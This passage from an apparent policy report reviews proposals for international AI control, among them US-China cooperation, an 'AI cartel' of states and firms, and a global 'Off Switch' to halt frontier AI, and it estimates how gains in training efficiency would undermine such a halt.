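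Zheng Lefeng, who replied to Chan in the same collection, thinks cooperation between the two countries is necessary but far from enough. Nuclear controls kept bombs from terrorists mainly by making governments guard scarce materials. AI models are cheap, useful and widely available, so he would focus on preventing the most catastrophic uses and bring in other countries through the United Nations.

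The common interest is much weaker when the actor is a state. China is Russia's main supplier of electronics, a Chinese company sold Iran a satellite, and Chinese developers publish the models that North Korea probably adapts. China does not want a neighbour to start a nuclear war or a pandemic, but it may not see a moderately capable chatbot in North Korea as a step towards either. It would also give up influence over its partners if it helped enforce an American policy.

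Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control is unsuited to AI because inspectors would need access to other countries' military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to tell military systems from civilian ones, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to rich markets. North Korea and the Houthis have no such access to lose, so the cartel would restrain them only if its members also refused to supply them.

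Barnett and Scher propose a much stricter plan, in which governments would build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would then halt frontier AI development until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Barnett and Scher rate the plan's risk of misuse as low but admit it would be difficult to carry out.

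Better training methods would make a halt to AI development harder to enforce each year. Suppose inspectors had to stop anyone from reaching an ability that now takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, after five years the same ability would take about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which 600 modern chips could supply in 100 days. At sixfold a year, 19 chips would be enough, and they could be smuggled in a van. A halt that lasted decades would therefore have to slow research into training methods as well as limit chips, and models already downloaded could not be recalled.
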